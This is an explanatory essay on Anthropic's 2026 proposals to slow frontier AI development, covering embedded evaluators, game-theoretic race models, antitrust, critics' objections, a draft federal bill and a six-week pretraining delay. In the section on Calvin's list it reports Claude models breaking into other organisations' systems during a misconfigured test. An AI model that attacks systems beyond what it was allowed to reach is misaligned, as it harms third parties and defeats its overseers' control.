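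The only step Anthropic took alone does not slow anything down. An evaluator can watch a company train a dangerous model at full speed and accurately report it. Amodei argues that this step should come first because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down unless someone can check it. Puel was right to call the commitment modest, but wrong to call it the first unilateral one by an AI company. Anthropic had also described its 2023 policy as "unilaterally" adopted, and that policy included a promise to pause.

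Anthropic began recruiting evaluators within a week. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Claude models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them.

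In October Anthropic gave similar access to a team from METR. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, but that evaluators could examine that information and publish their conclusions. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported that the METR team has six researchers with Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

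### Why two willing companies might still race

Anthropic was describing a coordination problem when it said that a lone pause would only change who leads. The invented scores below show how two companies could both want a joint slowdown and still race. In each pair, company A's score comes first. Higher scores are better, and they cover everything the companies care about, including safety, revenue and influence.

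| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | 8, 8 | 2, 6 |
| **Company A races** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Both companies like the joint slowdown best. But if B races, A scores 2 by slowing and 4 by racing. With these scores, A will slow only if it thinks B is more likely than not to slow too.

If companies have these preferences, one company's slowdown would lead others to slow, provided they can see it. Once A slows and evaluators confirm it, B scores 8 for slowing and 6 for racing, so B slows too.

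Anthropic's statement fits a different set of preferences, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. If racing while the other company slows is worth 9, because being first is valuable, each company scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. Both then race and end up with 4, when they could have had 8 if both had slowed. If A slows first, B takes the lead.

Even then, an agreement can work if evaluators are likely to catch a company that breaks it. Suppose that when one company is caught, the other also starts racing and both score 4. A company that cheats then scores 9 if it isn't caught and 4 if it is. If the chance of being caught is above 20%, cheating scores less on average than the 8 the company would get by keeping its word. The evaluators can therefore miss some violations, but both companies need to have them. Those at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI, but they can't tell Anthropic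 whether OpenAI is complying.

If a third company refuses to slow down and overtakes the other two, their joint slowdown might be worth only 3 to each of them, and they would race even if they trusted each other completely. The second step therefore needs nearly every frontier company in the democracies to take part, and the third step has to deal with China.

In April, Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubted that coordination was so difficult. She pointed out that Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Elon Musk all said that AI was a huge risk to humanity while apparently giving in to the race, and asked what stopped four people in their position from agreeing. By mid-September, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Musk had also responded favourably to Amodei's essay.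 This is encouraging, but a chief executive who planned to race while the others slowed would also praise the idea. Embedded evaluators at his company would be better evidence that he meant it.

### Where competition law matters

US antitrust law strictly limits agreements between competitors to restrict output, because cartels use them to raise prices. If two AI companies agreed to train fewer models, or to train them later, a court might treat them as a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests and information sharing. The pause that Anthropic raised in June would go further than such cooperation, and Felstead warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

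Much of what Amodei wants is legal. A company can invite evaluators in or delay its own model without making any agreement with a competitor, and companies can lawfully slow down when a statute requires it. The legal difficulty arises when companies promise each other limits that no government has ordered, and such promises are a large part of the second step. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support.

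*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Suspicion is warranted, since companies legally allowed to discuss when to release their models could easily go on to discuss prices, or rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. This is an argument against a broad exemption, but a narrow one could cover only safety limits, expire after a fixed time and require a government official to attend the talks.

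### Sacks: the companies are free to slow down now

David Sacks thought that the companies needed no antitrust exemption to slow down. Sacks, a technology investor, chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that he told Amodei and Altman that they are the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". He said they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability. He also questioned METR's independence.

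Sacks is right that no law prevents Anthropic or OpenAI from slowing down. But he told them to "agree", and antitrust law may punish such an agreement. He also opposed the legal protection that would make it safe to sign. If he meant that each company should slow down alone, his advice works for companies with the first set of preferences above but not for those in a prisoner's dilemma.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a leading company can slow down a little. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, it could delay by six weeks and still be about six weeks ahead. Its statement that a lone pause only changes who leads is therefore true only of pauses longer than its lead. Sacks's criticism has some merit for shorter pauses, and Anthropic partly conceded this in November by delaying its next model.

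Product liability, his alternative to an approval process, makes a company pay for the harm its products cause. The European Union's strict version, which will apply to standalone software from 9 December, does not require victims to prove that the company was at fault. The threat of damages gives a company good reason to prevent ordinary accidents. It deters catastrophes less, because a company cannot pay more than it has and nobody could sue if AI killed everyone. The botnet Amodei described could do more damage than Anthropic's roughly $122 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover.

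### Karpf: Amodei should not set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei means what he says. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He thinks every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any part that got in its way.

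Anthropic's record supports the last charge. Seven months before Amodei's essay, it withdrew its promise to pause, when it expected that keeping the promise would start to hurt the company. The share sale is less direct evidence, because a company can go public and still train its models more slowly. But the sale would raise money for more computing power, so Amodei was asking the industry to slow down while preparing to fund faster progress.

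Karpf also expected the embedded evaluators to fail. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expected that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for a job there. An evaluator whose salary came from Anthropic's backers would not be independent. He thought the arrangement would resemble Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed. He also quoted the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

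Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. That rule addresses Karpf's worry about who pays evaluators, but not the temptation to take a better-paid job at Anthropic later.

METR's first report under the new arrangement gives some evidence for both sides. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which was Amodei's first reason for slowing down. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not just the fixed categories it had described in October. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would probably not have told the public how much was missing. But outsiders who want to check whether AI research is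 accelerating still can't see most of the best evidence.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is consistent with pacing, because publishing methods that make AI research faster would speed up everyone else. But a company protecting its commercial secrets would make much the same redactions. A government inspector could read such evidence without publishing it and could order a company to change course, whereas independent evaluators can only try to persuade it.

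Karpf's conclusion that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself is only partly fair. Amodei asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, said that his second step would require government support, and wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI. But companies would help to write the standards, and Anthropic already follows the practices that it wants governments to impose on its competitors. Karpf would prefer stronger public enforcement. He cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. A government could set the pace of AI development without Amodei, but in September 2026 the American government did not want to.

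### The political rejection

Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called the dire warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (MPR News, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

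Amodei responds to the fear of losing to China by arguing that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice America's lead. If America is two years ahead and export controls hold China to its present speed, American companies could spend one of those years on safety and still be ahead. If the lead is only six months, a one-year slowdown would put China ahead unless China slowed down too. Trump's objection is therefore strong against a long slowdown by America alone but weak against a short one. It is also weaker if a country gains nothing by being the first to build AI it can't control.

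On 29 September Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so a version of Amodei's first step has spread beyond Anthropic. But the promise creates no legal duty, so the accord is open to Karpf's objection about banks.

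The White House has made a small start on the third step by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in November. The hotline could help the two governments manage an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

The second step, which would slow companies down, has the least political support. Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought neither significant safety legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a major incident. If Garekar is right, governments would begin to set a pace only after the kind of event Amodei wants to prevent.

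## Nathan Calvin's list of contradictions and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 Amodei publicly answered Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed Anthropic's alleged contradictions. Politico had just published a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and many AI safety advocates thought it dangerously weak. On 19 October Calvin wrote that the company's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei replied on X two days later with a list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at Anthropic's expense.

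### Calvin's nine items

Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced Calvin's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and summed up its central question as "what even is Anthropic?" The columns on the right sort the items by the danger they relate to, whether they concern releasing or developing models, and what Anthropic loses or gains.

| Calvin's item | Danger | Release or development | Cost or gain to Anthropic |
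|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A team to design its own chips | Loss of control, through faster progress | Both | Pays now for more computing power later |
| 2. Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Loss of control, through faster progress | Both | Pays now for more computing power later |
| 3. Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Loss of control | Development | Gains speed |
| 4. Heavy use of computing power to accelerate AI research | Loss of control | Development | Pays for speed |
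| 5. The withdrawal of the promise to pause | Both misuse and loss of control | Both | Escapes a possible cost |
| 6. A weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on using models inside the company | Loss of control | Development | Escapes a constraint |
| 7. A letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration | Loss of control | Neither | Protects its reputation |
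| 8. The remark "you can't do safety from second place" | Loss of control, through racing | Development | Costs nothing |
| 9. A draft federal bill that would override parts of state law | Both misuse and loss of control | Mainly release | Lighter regulation |

The items on Calvin's list differ greatly in size. One is Anthropic's chip design team, which Wang reported in August was a response to a shortage of processors (*Anthropic builds in-house chip design team*, 2026). By November the team had 15 people, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering*, 2026). The team will not affect the speed of AI development much for some time.

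The computing deals matter far more. In early September, the news site The Information counted $517 billion of them, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an industry newsletter. Anthropic needs some of that capacity to serve customers, but Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving them accounted for less than a third of its computing bill for the first half of 2026.

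### The draft federal bill

Calvin's ninth item had started the argument. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each frontier company and its models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The department could then ask a federal court to block the model.

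The court could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In exchange for these rules, companies would no longer have to obey some state laws on AI safety.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft on X. Mowshowitz (2026) went through Cimino's defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

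Cimino wrote that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and then only narrowly. He promised to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong standard.

Cimino compared the proposed power to block models to how courts handle urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He wanted a real burden of proof, so that officials could not abuse the power. Mowshowitz took the danger of abuse seriously but thought the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. He said it already did this in practice, as it had with Anthropic's Fable 5, but in an improvised way that had damaged relations with allies. He also noted that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only way to see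 what was happening inside it.

Cimino said the thresholds came directly from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government might well have been unable to act on the evidence that convinced Amodei. He had called for a slowdown partly because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Commerce could have cited loss of control, one of the three listed causes, but it would also have had to persuade a judge that a disaster that might be 6 to 12 months away was "imminent".

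The draft also left out pacing. Cimino said that ideas like those in Amodei's September essay were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into policy language. Mowshowitz thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic offered such a draft as a starting point as late as September.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Critics disagreed about how the draft compared with the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker and argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Mowshowitz found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would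 override so much state law.

### Amodei's nine costly choices

Amodei wrote that he was a fan of Calvin's investigative work and that something would be wrong if nobody harshly criticised a company of Anthropic's size. He then argued that Anthropic's sacrifices over the past year "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

| Amodei's item | Danger | Release or development | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
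| 1. A key role in California's SB 53 and other state laws | Both | Both, mainly through disclosure | Political risk |
| 2. Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Misuse | Release | Some customers |
| 3. The delayed release of Mythos-class models | Misuse | Release | Sales and part of its lead |
| 4. The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Both | Mainly release | Political risk |
| 5. The dispute with the Pentagon | Misuse | Terms of use | Government business |
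| 6. Support for export controls on chips | Misuse by authoritarian states | Development by Chinese rivals | Unclear, since it hinders competitors |
| 7. Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | Misuse | Release | Revenue |
| 8. Long reports on its models and their risks | Both | Both, through disclosure | Staff time and bad publicity |
| 9. A gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Neither directly | Neither | Possibly about $100 billion |

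Some of these actions had clear disadvantages for Anthropic. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported it when AI regulation was very unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He said the biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against Claude. He also said Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

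The Pentagon dispute is perhaps Anthropic's clearest sacrifice. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). An insincere company would have had good reason to accept the government's terms.

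The gift of stock may be the largest financial sacrifice. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 5% of the company would be worth $100 billion. But the gift's effect on AI risk depends on how the fund spends the money.

Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a great deal by making these choices and did not think any of them was a scheme. He added that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced the company's choice, sometimes in ways the public could not see. A forced choice can still be good, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if free to choose.

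### What holding back Mythos cost

The item on Amodei's list closest to a slowdown is the delayed release of the Mythos-class models. Anthropic first had these models, which are unusually good at hacking, in February 2026, but initially gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks.

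Such a delay can do lasting good, because a hole that defenders repair in widely used software stays repaired when attackers later get an equally capable model. By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses, roughly eight months after Anthropic first had this ability. For the first four of those months, the chosen defenders could use Mythos while the general public could not.

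Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He gave no dollar figure, but the company's revenue gives an idea of the scale. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, an average of $2.7 billion a month, or about $10.9 billion over four months. The table shows the sales Anthropic would have lost, based on different guesses about how much an earlier general release would have increased them.

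| Extra sales from an earlier release (invented) | Revenue lost over four months |
|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 billion |
| 15% | $1.6 billion |
| 30% | $3.3 billion |

The middle guess at the lost revenue equals Anthropic's reported adjusted operating profit for the whole half-year, although some of that revenue would have covered the cost of running the models. Revenue in the third quarter, the first full quarter after the general release, was higher than in the previous six months combined. But Anthropic was already growing very fast, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from Mythos.

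The shortage of processors suggests a lower figure. A company whose computers are already busy can't sell much more by releasing another model. It can only charge more or move customers between models. Anthropic could also still sell Mythos later, so it postponed some of this revenue rather than losing it all.

Anthropic delayed only the model's release, and the evidence points to faster development over the same months. Between February, when the company first had Mythos, and August, Claude's share of Anthropic's AI research rose to the 26% on Calvin's list. Holding back a model may even speed up research, because processors that are not serving customers can train its successor.

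This distinction matters more for loss of control than for misuse. Criminals can't use a model that nobody will sell them, but a misaligned model that helps write its successor's code is dangerous even before it goes on sale. Calvin's sixth item concerns this gap. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for four months, but its compliance framework has no binding rules about how the company uses its models internally.

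### Two lists about different things

Both lists can be accurate, because they mostly describe different kinds of conduct. Calvin's most substantial items are about how fast Anthropic develops AI and what could make it stop. Amodei's are about who may use the models, what the company tells the public and which laws it supports. None of his nine items limits the development of Anthropic's own models.

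Amodei's list is therefore a better reply to the charge of insincerity than to the critics' fourth premise, that Anthropic builds more capable models at full speed. A company that cared only about money probably wouldn't have fought the Pentagon or given away 5% of its stock, but those sacrifices don't show that Anthropic is building models any more slowly.

Large sacrifices also don't make one list "outweigh" the other, because Amodei was counting what Anthropic gave up, while Calvin was worried about risk to everyone else. Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies might cost billions and reduce that risk slightly, while giving a model more of the company's research to do might raise it a lot and even save money.

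### Whether the strategy excuses the first four items

Amodei's main reply was that "a good fraction" of what Calvin criticised follows from Anthropic's basic theory of change. He wrote that a race to the top works much better if the careful company is at the frontier. A company can't stay there without chips, computing power and AI that helps with research. So items 1 to 4 are ordinary business, and someone who accepts the strategy has no reason to call them contradictions.

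Amodei's reply is a sound answer to the charge of hypocrisy. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that safety research requires frontier models, and those models require computing power. But the reply only shows that Anthropic's conduct is consistent with its strategy. A critic who thinks the strategy makes the world more dangerous will see the same four items as examples of the harm.

The reply also sets no limit on spending, since it would justify $5 trillion of computing deals as easily as $500 billion if rivals were spending as much. To set a limit, Anthropic would have to say how close to the frontier it needs to be. Karpf pointed out in September that the company was already winning the race and "beating OpenAI at its own game". If so, it could slow down somewhat and remain at the frontier.

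Amodei also argued that the first four items came before his call to slow down. That is a fair defence of making those decisions at the time, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should continue them unchanged. Parekh reported that a draft of Anthropic's share prospectus, which surfaced on 20 October, included up to $150 billion of computing deals still under negotiation. Some of the capacity may be for customers, but eight months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic was bound by computing contracts that it mostly could not cancel.

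Items 3 and 4 are the hardest to dismiss as ordinary business. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, which is an example of the self-improvement that Amodei wanted companies to pursue very carefully or not at all. This fits the company's founding strategy, but it conflicts with his September essay unless Anthropic can show that it is being very careful.

Another critic, Hashim, judged the strategy by its results. He wrote that a large part of Anthropic's case for leading had been that it "gets you a seat at the table in Washington", where the company could press for policies strong enough to prevent a catastrophe. In his view, Anthropic used that access for the draft bill, and the company's business interests appeared to have won. He feared the bill could prevent stronger rules later, at a time when Congress seemed unusually open to them. On this argument, a frontier company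 gains influence but also interests that affect how it uses that influence.

Anthropic can cite its work in the states as counterevidence, and Amodei could also cite the safety frameworks that rivals adopted after Anthropic published its own. But Dubach argues that these frameworks don't prove Anthropic caused a race to the top, because companies facing the same regulatory pressure might have written similar documents anyway. The best evidence would be a costly safety practice that no regulator was demanding and that rivals copied soon after Anthropic adopted it. The Mythos delay would qualify if other companies also held back models with similar hacking abilities.

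Amodei defended items 5 and 6, the changes to the company's safety policies, on different grounds, saying that Anthropic needed the flexibility. Rigid rules can turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic's ambiguous biological tests had shown. But flexibility is useful to careless companies as well as careful ones, so the public would have to trust Anthropic's judgement to accept this defence, and Calvin was questioning that judgement.

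### The mistakes Amodei admitted

Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better and took responsibility for them.

In its letter to Congress, Anthropic described Claude's break-ins as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but it later retreated from that claim. A misconfigured test explains how Claude could reach other organisations' systems, but not why it chose to attack them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* names two faults in the models as well as poor security. The letter matters because lawmakers deciding whether to regulate AI need to know whether such incidents come from careless staff or the models themselves.

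Anthropic made the "second place" remark after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed 17 days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Amodei made a weaker claim in his reply to Calvin, writing that the forces behind a race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the careful company is at the frontier. Several companies can be at the frontier at once, so a company in second place may still be at the frontier.

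Taken literally, the remark would rule out most agreements to slow down. One company would still be second during a joint slowdown, and if every company believed it could do nothing for safety from second place, none would accept a limit that might leave it there. A rival that heard the remark could reasonably doubt that Anthropic would keep to an agreement under which it lost the lead.

The draft bill came up again on 7 December, when Amodei replied to another critic, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research group LawAI. Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about safety laws, but that people now had to judge the company by its actions. The Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn covered the exchange in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026).

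Amodei said his team had put Anthropic's framework into legislative language because some congressional offices had asked for it. He admitted that the team should not have made the text look like a complete bill, and that it would have overridden state law too broadly. He had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Wallstreetcn reported that he said this was because the text was not a serious attempt to pass a bill, and that for a real attempt he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

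That is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said in October. When the draft leaked, a spokesperson told Politico that "this bill" represented proposals the company had promoted since June, and added, "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." The spokesperson may have been defending the framework and not every clause, but congressional staff who received the text had no way of knowing that Anthropic's chief executive had never read it.

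Amodei contrasted the draft with his work on SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. He said he had thought the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, so he sketched several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the company's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. More recently, he said, Anthropic had pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had helped bring about the country's strongest such law, in Illinois.

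This substantial record led some readers to the opposite complaint. One asked why the head of a private company was drafting American laws at all. Anthropic can't easily satisfy both groups, because staying out of legislation would waste the influence that is supposed to justify its place at the frontier, while taking part means helping to write the rules for itself and its competitors.

Amodei promised that Anthropic's future conduct would settle the matter. The Chinese site Phoenix Technology published a translation of his post in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). In the post, he said Anthropic would support federal rules that mainly set a minimum standard for state laws rather than a maximum. Outsiders can check that promise against the next bill the company supports.

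### When Anthropic's approach would be enough

Mowshowitz called Anthropic "a frustrating company". He credited it with taking bold stands at substantial cost and building a relatively strong safety culture, though he thought that culture was inadequate. He argued that a company can be the best available option and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

His verdict depends on how hard AI safety is. If it is difficult but within reach of Anthropic's methods, so that the world mainly needs competent people who care about the future, he thinks the company could succeed once it fixes some poor operations. If it is much harder than that, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone". These two cases roughly match the intermediate and pessimistic scenarios Anthropic described in 2023.

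Amodei writes as though he is confident that the first is true. In November he argued that the risk of losing control depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models. Mowshowitz called this the "operational excellence theory of alignment" and complained that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is evidence that competence alone may not be enough.

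If the theory is right and safety depends on excellent operations, the mistakes on Calvin's list are more worrying. A misleading letter to Congress and a bill that the chief executive had not read are small operational failures. The break-ins, which Anthropic blamed partly on poor operational security, are a larger one. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei seemed to think that a few such errors were acceptable, since the right number is not zero. That is true of letters and draft bills, which Anthropic can correct. But Mowshowitz, objecting to Cimino's comparison with workplace hazards, argued that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

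## The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, less than six weeks after answering Calvin, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In it, he disclosed that Anthropic had slowed the development of its own models by postponing the pretraining of the next one, and he proposed a law that would slow its competitors as well.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. No incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

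Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). They come from teams that develop frontier models, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, and dozens of their colleagues had already moved in recent months. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), the planned work includes building highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, cleaning the data and training exercises that shape a model's behaviour, and replacing outside software with Anthropic's own.

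*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. The company has limited internal use of one frontier model until it has tested the model further. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable.

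During the delay, customers can still use every Claude model already on sale, including the two that Anthropic released on 9 November. Anthropic is also continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged in a footnote would make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

### How substantial six weeks is

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The description fits, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival and about a quarter of a six-month lead over China.

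The AI Futures Project, the non-profit group behind *AI 2027*, measured the delay differently, using a mathematical model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and got a far smaller number. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that postponing the training run delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

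The number is so small because pretraining is only one stage in building a model, and Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better training methods during the six weeks. A run that starts in January can use those methods, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the weeks that it is late.

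As a simplified example of that loss, suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does. Going without it for 42 days would then lose about two and a half days of work. If it would make research 50% faster, the same delay would lose 21 days of work. A six-week delay would therefore do more good later, when each new model speeds up research more.

Amodei's "far from all" and a model in which Anthropic recovers about 39 of the 42 days can both be true, because they concern different dates. The next Claude could reach customers five weeks late, while the dangerous model two or three generations later arrives only a few days late because the research has caught up by then. If so, Anthropic could lose weeks of sales and prestige but give the world only a few extra days before the dangerous model arrives.

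Lifland's figure also leaves out the delay's main purpose. He modelled how far the delay postpones capabilities, but Amodei justified it by the work Anthropic would do in the meantime. Six weeks spent cleaning training data could make the next model better aligned even if that model arrived on its original date. Better security could matter even more, because a lead over China is worth little if China can steal the model. The transfer of staff may also slow research itself, which Lifland's figure excludes because it covers only the postponed run.

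### Why a shorter wait does more

The 14-day wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay, but it has a much larger effect in the model if Anthropic maintains it throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI research becomes automated and progress accelerates. Lifland reports that it would then postpone a Superhuman AI Researcher by a median of about two weeks and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about four. A Superhuman AI Researcher is as good at AI research as the best people and can fully automate it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work, so it is the closer match to Amodei's "powerful AI".

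Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Wait before a new model may help with research | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
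| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposed law) | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, with a 60-day wait |

The pretraining delay happens once, while AI still needs a lot of human help with research, but the wait applies to every new frontier model, including those that will do nearly all the research. Researchers who follow the wait always work with a model at least 14 days behind the newest one, which slows them more as progress speeds up. The next table uses invented rates of acceleration to show how much slower they would be than researchers with immediate access.

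| Research speed doubles every | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 3% slower | 11% slower | 16% slower |
| Four months | 8% slower | 29% slower | 41% slower |
| Two months | 15% slower | 50% slower | 65% slower |

The losses also accumulate. Slower research delays the next model and the help it would give, so a 14-day wait can eventually lead to a loss of 37 days.

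The table also shows why people who disagree about recursive self-improvement might agree on a waiting period. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, pointed out that the policy has its largest effect when takeoff is fast and therefore more dangerous. People who expect slow progress can accept the policy because they would lose little by it.

All these estimates are uncertain, and Lifland's are the middle values of wide ranges. His estimate for the longer wait assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. If Anthropic applied its own wait only to major new models, its researchers could use every smaller improvement immediately and the delay would shrink.

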